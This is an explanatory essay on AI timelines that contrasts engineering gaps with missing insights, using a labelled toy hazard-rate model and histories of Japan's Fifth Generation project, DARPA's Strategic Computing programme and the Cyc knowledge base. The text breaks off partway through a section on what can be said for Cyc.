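# Engineering gaps or missing insights: what well-funded AI development can speed up

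## What the dispute is about and why it changes a forecast

Current AI systems write software and answer questions on almost any subject, but they have not yet changed the economy as steam power did. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will have an effect of that size, partly because they disagree about what the systems still lack. Some researchers think the remaining work is mostly engineering: developers need more reliable models, better data and better software around them, and can get these faster by spending more. Others think that at least one idea is missing and that no budget can determine when someone will find it. A great deal of money now depends on the answer. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the industry's capital spending on AI for the year at perhaps $600 billion.

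### The terms

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined **transformative AI** as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Software that did most office jobs as well as people do now, for less money, would probably qualify once firms adopted it, but a program that made lawyers a tenth faster would not. The definition leaves borderline cases unclear. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) conceded that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has specified which changes would count as comparable. A workable threshold is an effect on the economy and society at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

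Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is easier to define than transformative AI. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition is based on ability, while transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect, so one could arrive some years before the other. Most of the argument about what AI is still missing concerns ability.

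An **engineering gap** is a shortfall that known methods should close with more work, compute, data or testing. Speech is an example. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) point out that voice models from Sesame AI, a small startup, outperformed those of the largest AI companies at the time. They infer that the large companies had given speech low priority, and that known training techniques, better-labelled recordings and shorter delays would close much of the gap.

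A **missing insight** is an idea that nobody yet has, or that nobody yet recognises as the right one, without which more work on known methods will not reach the goal. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts, any expertise that the doctors could not put into words stayed out of the program. Further interviews would have produced further rules and left that hole where it was, because the program had no way to learn from cases. The odd thing is that the idea of learning from cases was already in print. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections between its units with experience, and today's language models descend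 from it. Most of the field preferred rules. (It also lacked the data and the computers to make learning work well, one reason why the line between engineering and insight is hard to draw.)

A **paradigm** is the shared method and set of assumptions within which a field works. AI was once built on hand-written rules, and its present paradigm is the pretrained transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that developers first train to predict enormous amounts of text and then train further for particular uses. Not every insight overturns a paradigm. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances by size into business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" and paradigm shifts. Their example of a standard breakthrough is the first reasoning models of 2024, which needed a new idea, working through a problem at length before answering, but were still transformers.

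### The two positions

On the engineering view, more of the same work has overcome the supposed barriers of the last few years. Khoja and Hiscott compared the models of 2025 with ten human cognitive abilities and found only one shortfall that business-as-usual engineering probably could not fix, which was continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment). Even there, they expected a standard breakthrough to be enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, regards most AI research as "meat and potatoes" work such as scaling, debugging and adjusting parameters, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, and models already do that kind of work well. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave odds of at least 60% that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist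 by the end of 2028. If progress comes from doing more of the known kinds of work, advances will arrive sooner with more funding, and sooner still if AI does the work itself.

Those who think an insight is missing start from how differently people and machines learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about fifty supervised hours. Waymo's robotaxi system has driven more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, and it can only drive. Language models stop learning when their training ends. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models alone will produce human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field has left an age of scaling and returned to an age of research. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six open problems in basic science, including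 planning at several levels of detail, learning from few examples, and coping with situations unlike the training data. On this view, rising test scores are a poor measure of how far AI is from human level, because they measure only what the present method can do, and no one can tell from their trend when that method will stop improving.

Recent evidence favours the engineering side, though by less than its supporters tend to claim. In late 2025 AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, went from unreliable to useful for programming. Wiblin could find no progress on the supposed blockers, including continual learning, that would explain the change. His best explanation is that more data and compute made each step less likely to fail, until agents could complete long chains of steps. This counts against the view that agents could not work without a new idea. But programming gives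 quick, automatic feedback on success, and much other work does not, so the supposed blockers may still limit AI there. Wiblin still lists "crucial capabilities" that current methods train badly among the reasons AGI could take much longer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Clark accepts that no AI system has yet produced a paradigm shift like the transformer.

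So the camps overlap more than one would expect from their slogans. Khoja and Hiscott accept that one breakthrough is still to come, yet they expect AGI within a few years. Putting numbers on the two kinds of gap helps explain how they can hold both views.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Every number in this calculation is made up. Suppose first that only an engineering gap remains and that closing it would take 8 years at today's effort. Suppose also that the time needed is inversely proportional to the square root of effort, since extra people and machines get in each other's way. Tenfold effort then divides the time by √10, or about 3.16, so closing the gap takes about 2.5 years.

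Now suppose that only one insight is missing. Nobody can say how far along the search is, so it makes no sense to forecast a completion date. A forecaster can instead use a **hazard rate**, the chance per year that an event will happen, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the median wait is ln 2 ÷ *h*. A rate of 8% a year gives a median of 8.7 years, close to the 8 years of the engineering case. But the spread is different, with a 10% chance that the insight comes within 1.3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 29.

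The effect of tenfold effort on this second forecast depends on how the hazard rate responds to effort, and people seldom state their assumption about that. If the hazard rate rises with the square root of effort, it goes from 8% to about 25% a year, and the median wait drops from 8.7 years to 2.7. If effort doesn't affect the hazard rate, the median wait stays at 8.7 years.

| Invented case | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
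|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering gap, today's effort | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Engineering gap, tenfold effort | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Insight, today's effort | 1.3 years | 8.7 years | 29 years |
| Insight, tenfold effort, hazard responds | 0.4 years | 2.7 years | 9.1 years |
| Insight, tenfold effort, hazard does not respond | 1.3 years | 8.7 years | 29 years |

The engineering rows are too neat, since real projects overrun. Still, ten years of engineering should reduce the work that remains, whereas in the insight rows, ten years without success leave the median wait unchanged at 8.7 more years if the hazard rate is known and constant.

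In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends stating a forecast as a broad probability distribution over arrival dates because experts have disagreed for so long. A missing insight would require a broad distribution even if all the experts agreed that it was missing and agreed on its hazard rate, which is the chance of finding it in a given year if it hasn't been found already.

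Both gaps could well be real. Suppose transformative AI needs both the engineering and the insight, and that more effort does not bring the insight sooner. If work on the two can proceed in parallel, tenfold spending cuts the engineering from 8 years to 2.5 but leaves the median arrival time at 8.7 years. It does raise the probability of having both within five years from zero to about a third. If the engineering can begin only after the insight, as when developers must build a new kind of model from scratch, tenfold spending cuts the median from 16.7 years to 11.2, entirely by shortening the engineering.

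### Random arrival and response to resources

The phrase "it needs an insight" combines two claims. The first is that the idea will arrive at random, so nobody can schedule it. The second is that more money, people and compute will not make it arrive sooner on average. Only the second would mean that spending can't speed up progress. Random arrival widens the range of dates in a forecast, but more spending could still make the expected date earlier.

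Some work also takes a predictable amount of time that a larger budget hardly changes. For example, testing whether a battery lasts ten years in ordinary use takes about ten years.

Davidson's 2021 formal model separates randomness from resources. He treats the history of AI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and revises his estimate of that chance as the trials fail. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the chance of AGI arriving within a given period is one minus the product of the chances that it does not arrive in each year. On Davidson's central assumptions, the chance was 1 in 300 in 1956, the field's first year, and 65 years of failure lower it only to about 1 in 365. A long wait is therefore weak evidence that the wait will continue, at least for someone who expected a hard problem from the start.

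His choice of what counts as a trial matters most here. If a trial is a calendar year, resources have no effect, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. If a trial is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI, a fast-growing field gets through more trials each year, and the estimate was 8%. With trials counted as 1% increases in the largest amount of compute used to develop a system, it was 15%, though part of that rise came from assuming a later start to serious work. The percentages are out of date, but the comparison still holds, because the arrival of AGI is equally random under all three definitions and only the response to resources differs. When trials are percentage increases in a running total, effort has to keep growing to keep the hazard rate up. A workforce that jumps tenfold and then stays level gets through fewer trials each year after the jump.

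The forecast also depends on how many ideas are missing. The forum essay argues that progress in basic science is hard to predict, and also that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. The second claim does not follow from the first. At the invented hazard rate of 8% a year, a single insight has a 55% chance of arriving within ten years. Lowering that chance below 10% would require a hazard rate of about 1% a year, and some reason to believe that rate. The essay's real support is its list of six problems, all of which need solutions. Six independent insights at 8% a year have only about a 3% chance of all arriving within ten years, and the median wait for the last of them is nearly 28 years. The list is open to dispute, and so is the essay's claim that language models have made no progress on any item in it. Khoja and Hiscott count one breakthrough where the essay counts six, and that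 alone could explain much of the difference between their forecasts.

LeCun and Sutskever are sceptical of scaling, but both act as though resources can help researchers find new ideas. LeCun has launched a startup, AMI Labs, to pursue an alternative to language models, and Sutskever expects his new age of research to run on "big computers". They object to where the resources go. Spending ten times as much on larger transformers might not speed up the discovery of an idea outside the paradigm, and could delay it by drawing good people away. Investment in a startup is only weak evidence that money speeds up discovery, since an investor may profit from owning an idea even if the money didn't bring it any sooner.

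Past programmes offer some evidence on whether resources bring ideas sooner. For each programme, we can ask what was missing, who knew at the time that it was missing, and whether resources supplied it. Asking who knew guards against hindsight. An idea looks like the obvious next step once somebody has found it, so it is easy to mistake a lack of insight for a lack of effort. Rosenblatt's contemporaries, for example, knew about his algorithm but funded rule-based systems instead.

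## Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer that would reason from stored knowledge. A year later, partly in response, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to develop machines that could see, understand speech and plan. Both programmes had large budgets by the standards of AI research at the time, and both ended in the early 1990s without producing machine intelligence. But some parts worked very well, and comparing them with the rest helps to show what was missing.

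*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of the Japanese project at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million at the time. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts DARPA's spending at $1,000,417,775.68, a total Roland got from the Defense Department through a freedom-of-information request. Using the inflation factor in the 2018 essay *ARPA and SCI*, the Japanese project cost about $1.1 billion in today's money and the American programme about $2.7 billion. Both conversions are rough because the agencies spread their spending over a decade.

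### Reasoning by logic in Japan

The Japanese planners chose their method at the start. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which opened in April 1982 to run the project, took logical inference over stored knowledge to be the core function of future computers, and its *Aim of the Project* names logic programming as their basic language. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them without being given the steps. For example, a program might contain the facts that Hana is Ken's parent and Ken is Mio's parent, and the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. If a user asks who Mio's grandparent is, the computer matches the question to the rule, searches for facts that satisfy it, and returns Hana.

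Inference of this kind can be divided among many processors, which can work on different conditions at the same time. ICOT therefore built "parallel inference machines" with up to about 1,000 processors, and a language for them called KL1. When several rules fit a question, an ordinary logic program tries one and goes back to try another if the first fails, whereas a KL1 program commits to one rule as soon as a short test attached to that rule succeeds. The processors then don't have to keep track of abandoned branches, but programmers have to write any wider search themselves.

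By fiscal 1991 the project had a yearly budget of ¥7.2 billion, with 90 people at ICOT and another 500 at its contractors (Uchida 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*). The machines worked, and in late 1991 ICOT's theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. It later proved some open problems in quasigroup theory, a branch of algebra. Other teams wrote programs to compare protein sequences and to predict possible judgments in criminal cases. In its *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT claimed that its system was the fastest symbol-processing machine in existence.

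ICOT delivered the prototype it had promised, but few people had a use for it. MITI's assessment committee rated the results highly as academic work but judged them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years. All the major software ran only on ICOT's special machines, while companies were starting to sell general-purpose parallel computers. MITI then spent ¥1.3 billion a year on a two-year follow-on project, mostly to rewrite the software for ordinary machines. Roland and Shiman say much of the original motive was machine translation, but it was not among the research themes ICOT carried into the follow-on. One lasting result was trained researchers, about 30 of whom moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993, according to Uchida.

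Britain also responded to the Japanese project. A government mission visited Japan in October 1981, and from 1984 to 1990 Britain ran the Alvey programme, which supported information technology broadly rather than one kind of machine. It also paid for "knowledge engineering", which meant turning what experts know into rules. The three governments organised their programmes differently but had much the same idea of how a computer would become intelligent.

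### Expert systems, vision and speech at DARPA

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid in which better chips would allow better computers, and better computers would allow better AI. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would want to see concrete products, so he insisted on three military applications: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. In its October 1983 plan, DARPA proposed to spend $50 million in the first year and later $150 million a year, and to create 15 to 20 new research groups of about 100 professionals each.

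All three applications relied on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules to the facts of a case. Writing the rules was slow. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections, took 20 person-years to produce. The table lists DARPA's targets, as Roland and Shiman report them, and the labour each would have taken at MYCIN's rate.

| System | Rules | Rules applied per second | Person-years at MYCIN's rate |
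|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert system of 1983 | 2,000 | 50–100 | about 80 |
| Driverless vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 | about 270 |
| Naval battle management | 20,000 | no figure | about 840 |
| Goal for the whole programme | 30,000 | 12,000 | about 1,260 |

Kahn and his colleagues believed that slow computers had held expert systems back and that DARPA's new machines would fix this. They also hoped for a generic system, a ready-made reasoning program into which users could load the rules of almost any field. DARPA hired two California startups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. IntelliCorp got about $1.3 million to combine abilities that other researchers had only worked on separately, such as planning, comparing hypothetical situations and explaining conclusions. Nobody managed to combine them. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, saw so little promise in expert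 systems that he cut their funding. The application teams wrote separate software for each job.

The pilot's assistant best shows which problems came from slow computers and which did not. It consisted of five expert systems, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. In a simulator test in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computation. The managers weren't worried, because they expected small computers to be fast enough by 1993. The project ended around 1991 for other reasons. The expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers tried to fix this by having the software infer what the pilot wanted, but they could not get it to recognise certain manoeuvres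 and predict the resulting positions accurately. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, Air Force officers who ran the project, wrote in 1991 that it "often needed nonexistent technology", including better ways to reason under uncertainty and to model the pilot.

Naval battle management went much better. At Pearl Harbor, DARPA's contractors installed a test system near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters and gave it the same data the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried each version and told the programmers what to improve. According to the Good Science Project, by 1987 the system could finish planning tasks in 90 minutes that used to take 15 hours. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART, a logistics program from the same period, helped so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. Rules work well for fleet planning because the information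 on ships, stores and distances is already in a database, whereas software for driving or air combat must first extract such information from raw signals.

DARPA wanted its driverless vehicle to travel 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Vision researchers warned that the goal was premature. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped design the applications, thought their estimates too cautious and raised them by about 20%, until the researchers objected and they settled on a compromise. In tests, according to Roland and Shiman, quoted in *ARPA and SCI*, the vision system could find the edge of the road on some days and not on others. Tree shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt tracked onto the road all confused it, as did the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac. Because the vehicle had to pass public demonstrations, the contractor, Martin Marietta,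 concentrated on the abilities that each one required. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so its makers couldn't test it in a parking lot. DARPA cancelled the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon's research vehicles from the same programme could do far more than any autonomous vehicle of 1983, but they still couldn't do what DARPA had promised.

Speech recognition succeeded with a different method, hidden Markov models, which treat a spoken word as a chain of unseen states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. The computer estimates these probabilities from recordings, then picks the words most likely to have produced the sounds it receives, so nobody has to explain how they recognise a vowel. DARPA had cut most of its speech contracts in the mid-1970s, but supporters at universities and contractors kept the work going, and the method was available when funding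 returned. DARPA also supplied a standard set of recordings and tested all the teams on them every year. By the autumn of 1989, a system called Sphinx could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, close to real time. These systems still could not cope with noise or natural grammar in 1990, but Roland and Shiman conclude that speech recognition met or exceeded the ambitious goals of 1983.

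The parallel computers did better than planned. DARPA had aimed for a billion operations a second by 1992, and in May 1991 an Intel machine it had helped fund reached 8.6 billion. DARPA also ran MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers email in a chip design and get back a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. According to *ARPA and SCI*, MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989. But in 1993 government auditors found that software for the parallel computers was too primitive to make them useful, and a year later the best-known maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy.

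### Management, computing power or ideas

Poor management is one possible explanation for the failure of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because nobody connected its parts, and they count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, none of which lasted. Kahn and Cooper disagreed about whether the technology or the applications should lead, and both left in 1985. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987, and Kahn and Cooper's successors kept changing course.

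Poor management surely wasted time and money, but it doesn't explain which goals were met. With the same turnover and cuts, DARPA got working speech recognition but no working generic expert system. Japan's project kept one institute, ICOT, and one technical plan for eleven years, and its logic machines didn't lead to general intelligence either. Roland and Shiman themselves give a better explanation on their last page, where they contrast Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft. Good managers can connect components that exist or are within reach, as Apollo's did, but some components of machine intelligence had yet to be invented.

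Lack of computing power explains more, especially for vision. DARPA's planners estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The computers of the day ran 30 to 40 million, so they were between 250 and about 3,300 times too slow. Even excellent vision software would have struggled on hardware that slow, and the computer also had to fit inside the vehicle.

The explanation is much weaker for expert systems, because faster computers did arrive and the rules didn't become any more intelligent. The difficulty of programming parallel machines doesn't seem to explain this. Roland and Shiman say that most logical reasoning in AI had to happen one step after another, so it could not easily be spread over many processors, but ICOT did spread it over its processors with almost no loss of efficiency, and the gain in usefulness was small. One reason may be that the possibilities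 in a search multiply at every step. If a program has ten options at each step, a computer 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. *ARPA and SCI* argues that expert systems ran into this kind of combinatorial explosion and also had no good way to take in raw sights and sounds. It concludes that 1980s AI lacked both the computing power to do much and the methods to use that power if it had come.

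The missing method was in print for most of the programme. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, a procedure for training neural networks with several layers. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. Developers still train language models this way. People at DARPA also knew about the revival of neural networks. Roland and Shiman note that it influenced the programme in the late 1980s, before interest faded again.

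DARPA almost certainly could not have had modern AI even if it had backed the right people in 1986. *ARPA and SCI* paraphrases Hinton's explanation of why neural networks disappointed at the time: computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some technical details wrong, such as how to set a network's starting values. The first two problems were shortages of resources, but the third was a set of small missing ideas that would have been hard to discover without computers big enough to try large networks on.

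Whether 1980s AI lacked ideas or computing power depends on the method. Hand-written rules couldn't make good use of much more computing power. Neural networks could have, but far too little was available, and most funders didn't yet see them as the answer. In 1986 the main idea was missing only in the weaker sense that too few people recognised it.

The vision researchers knew they lacked methods and said so. But the planners of the expert systems work thought they had the right approach and needed faster machines, as people can when they are missing an insight.

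### What ten times the money would have changed

With ten times the budget, DARPA could have built faster computers sooner and given them to more researchers. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 to 24 months, ten times the money would buy as much computing power as waiting five to seven years. Closing a 1,000-fold shortfall, the low end of Hinton's "thousands", would take 15 to 20 years at that rate. Tenfold spending would therefore have cut the wait for neural networks by about a third, if DARPA had spent the money on them. The networks would also have needed far more data.

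Even with ten times the money, DARPA probably wouldn't have chosen to fund neural-network researchers. Strategic Computing roughly tripled DARPA's yearly support for AI, from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer already saw a risk of having more money than scientists. When DARPA invited proposals for expert systems in 1984, it received fifty and funded seven. A bigger budget would have paid for more of the fifty. Some of the money might have reached neural-network researchers by accident, which is the best argument that tenfold funding would have led to the missing insight sooner. The argument is modest because the reviewers would still have believed in rule-based AI.

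More money for writing rules would have changed even less. Assuming a person-year cost $100,000, writing 30,000 rules at MYCIN's pace would have cost about $126 million. DARPA could have afforded this, since it was less than three years of its AI budget. The harder problem was getting so many rules to work together sensibly. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to enter common sense by hand on a much larger scale.

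Data might have been the best investment, though nobody had much reason to think so in 1983. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen observes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had backed networking research instead of AI. DARPA's networking manager had kept his field out of Strategic Computing at the start. The web later supplied much of the text from which language models learn, so a larger networking budget might have done more for AI in the long run than a larger AI budget, though no one could have planned that result on a ten-year schedule.

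### Whether these cases apply to current AI

*ARPA and SCI* argued in 2018 that this history has little bearing on AI today, because current methods already improve with computing power. Neural networks can use almost any amount of data and computation and keep getting better, and the same general technique handles both images and language. An expert system on a machine a million times faster would still have only its original rules. If that is right, the closest modern counterpart to Strategic Computing would be a programme that spent billions on a method whose results no longer improved with more data and computation.

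This reply is largely correct, and it refutes the simple argument that AI enthusiasts were wrong in 1983 and so are wrong now. DARPA's planners assumed that speed would make expert systems more capable. They had no record of expert systems improving steadily as computers got faster, whereas developers today have such a record for neural networks. It is also much easier to believe that more money will help when earlier increases have helped.

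The reply is weaker as an argument that nothing is missing. Speech recognition in the 1980s also learned from data, benefited from faster machines and had a yearly test to measure its progress. That progress did not help the pilot's assistant predict what another aircraft would do. Today's models could likewise improve steadily without gaining some other ability.

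## Cyc and the attempt to enter common sense by hand

DARPA's planners thought that expert systems needed faster computers, but Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought they needed more knowledge. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine*, he believed that computers lacked common sense and that better chips and bigger memories would not supply it. In late 1984 he started the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to enter what everybody knows about the world into a computer by hand. The project lasted about forty years, making it an unusually long test of the claim that only engineering remains.

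### Lenat's argument

Lenat had earlier written two programs, AM and Eurisko, to make discoveries on their own. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. Both programs produced results that surprised him and then stalled, and he attributed this to their lack of knowledge. Lenat (1989) argued in *When Will Machines Learn?* that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, and that a program with hardly any knowledge will therefore learn almost nothing.

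Lenat thought the same lack of common-sense knowledge kept programs from understanding what they read. People who read "The box is in the pen" realise that the pen is an enclosure, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program can't learn such facts from books until it already knows enough of them to understand the books. Lenat's solution was to have people enter the first large stock of knowledge by hand.

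Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) laid out the plan in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. People would hand-code a broad knowledge base for about a decade. By then the program would learn faster by reading than people could enter knowledge by hand, and after perhaps another decade of reading it would know about as much as a person. It would then do its own research to go beyond human knowledge.

Their best evidence was Dendral, a program that Edward Feigenbaum had helped build to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one compound, nearly 43 million structures were possible. Rules about chemical bonds cut that to 14.7 million, rules for reading a mass spectrograph cut it to 1.3 million, and two more batches of rules left only one. Knowledge clearly helped Dendral, but the program did a single narrow task, so its success is weak evidence that a broad stock of facts would enable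 a program to learn by itself.

*CYC* (1985), the project's founding paper by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had written two years earlier that common-sense facts and methods were "only very partially understood" and that understanding them better was the key problem of the field. The Cyc team assumed instead that AI had understood enough about representation and inference for years, and that nobody had sat down and done the work. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated method of control that is still unknown. They thought the remaining problems were engineering and that no insight was missing.

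### How Cyc drew a conclusion

The facts in Cyc are too obvious to appear in textbooks. One example from Lenat (1995), a later paper also called *CYC*, is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

The 1985 paper shows how such facts might help an expert system. Suppose a medical expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails when patients lie or misunderstand, and in an ordinary expert system a programmer has to add each exception after it causes a wrong diagnosis. Cyc's designers wanted the program to work out the exceptions itself. The expert tells Cyc that an interview question is a kind of query, and Cyc already has more general entries that connect queries to communicating and remembering. The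 entry for communicating says that, to succeed, the listener must be able to understand the speaker and the speaker must want to get the message across. The entry for remembering adds that the memory must be accurate.

When a user asks how an interview question can go wrong, Cyc finds nothing stored under interview questions, so it goes up to the general entries and negates each of their conditions. The patient may not have understood the question, may not have wanted to answer truthfully, or may have misremembered, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply. Nobody had to enter these exceptions for medicine, and the same general entries would produce much the same ones for a police interview.

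The method is clever, but it can only return conditions that somebody has entered. If nobody has entered the fact that background noise can drown out an answer, Cyc will not return it.

### Plans and results

The team planned to carefully encode about 400 very different encyclopedia articles, along with the common sense that each article took for granted. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained people would copy and edit those entries to cover the other 30,000 or so articles. At a paragraph a day, Lenat and colleagues expected this to take about 150 person-years. By one account, researchers who met at Stanford in 1983 had earlier estimated the effort at 1,000 to 3,000 person-years.

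In 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected about five million by mid-1990 and about fifty million by the end of 1994, when learning from text would start to take less effort than typing in entries. He half-jokingly named 1 September 1994 as the day this would happen. The table compares these plans with Lenat's 1995 count and two later counts, one from an undated column in Cognitive World and the other from Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), which Liu calls an obituary for the project.

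| Source | Status | Size | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat and colleagues | planned | 30,000 articles | 150 | not given |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum | planned | under 1 million frames | 200 | $50 million |
| Lenat (1989) | planned for end of 1994 | about 50 million entries | not given | not given |
| Lenat (1995) | reached | about 1 million axioms | 100 | not given |
| Cognitive World | reached | 15 million "things" | not given | not given |
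| Liu | reached | 30 million rules | 2,000 | $200 million |

Frames and axioms are different units. A frame is a record that holds several facts about one concept, so a million frames is more than a million axioms. The labour figures conflict too. Lenat counted one person-century in 1995, but a year later *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (Yuret, 1996) called Cyc a two person-century effort. Yuret may have been repeating the planned figure. Lenat thought the exact number of assertions was unimportant. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one general assertion that occupations rarely overlap replaced about a million separate ones, such as that surgeons are rarely masons.

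Even so, it is fairly clear that the take-off didn't come, although over its lifetime Cyc used ten times the labour and four times the money (ignoring inflation) of the 1987 plan. Its labour also fell within the much more cautious range from 1983. Cyc missed the 1989 forecast for entries by a wide margin, but by Liu's count it held about thirty times as many rules as in 1995.

Typing in the knowledge was a real engineering problem, and the Cyc team handled it well. They entered a million axioms in 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year, whereas MYCIN, the medical program of the 1970s, grew by about 24 rules per person-year. MYCIN's rules came from specialists and were surely harder to get, but a 400-fold gap is large. Subtracting Lenat's totals from Liu's leaves 29 million rules in 1,900 person-years after 1995, or about 15,000 per person-year. Some of that labour presumably went into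 applications, so the true rate of entry was probably higher. Still, Lenat had predicted that the rate would rise sharply once Cyc could read, and it seems to have risen by about half over three decades.

Cyc eventually got twenty times the labour it had used by 1995, and the extra labour produced more rules. This suggests that ten times the money would have done the same.

### Why Cyc did not learn to read

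Reading turned out to require more than facts. One encyclopedia article said that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The Cyc team found six things this could mean. The wings might be short in centimetres, for example, or short compared with those of other water birds. The article meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body, by the standards of water birds. A person entering the article into Cyc could see this and choose the right form. A program reading the article by itself would have to make a choice like this for nearly every sentence.

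Cyc also had trouble with context, because many common-sense assertions hold only in some situations. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, but the first part fails in the dark and the second during heart surgery. At first the team put all assertions into one pool and tried to word them so that they held everywhere. Later they tagged each assertion with the contexts in which it was true, and when Cyc moved an assertion to another context, it had to bring along any assumptions that the two did not share. By 1995 most of the team's daily work was building specialised contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or a supermarket. The founding paper had assumed that a few hundred articles would bring out most of common sense, but the list of possible situations has no obvious end.

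This is the same brittleness that earlier expert systems had. Lenat and Feigenbaum had joked that a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a rusty car, because it contained no information about cars. Cyc did contain that information, but it still depended on somebody having foreseen the kind of situation it would face.

A larger stock of facts also made searching harder. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. Thirty million would allow 900 times as many. People think of the relevant fact almost at once, but nobody knew how to make a program do that. The 1987 paper proposed to "finesse it for now" and study the problem once the knowledge base was large. By 1989 the team had written about two dozen specialised inference methods. By 1995 they had given up completeness, so Cyc could fail to find a conclusion that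 followed from its assertions, and adding an assertion did not guarantee that it could do anything new.

So a team can do most of the work it planned and still miss its goal if it is wrong about what the work will lead to. Lenat was right that understanding language takes an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, but he wrongly thought that people had to enter it first. In 1995 he wrote that statistics could not settle who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models, which learn from the statistics of text, now routinely handle such sentences without a hand-entered knowledge base. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed this kind of approach, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who hoped for an elegant shortcut.

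### What can be said for Cyc

Cyc did do some useful things. By 1995 a prototype could check databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee hired before he was born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc said it was finally ready for work.

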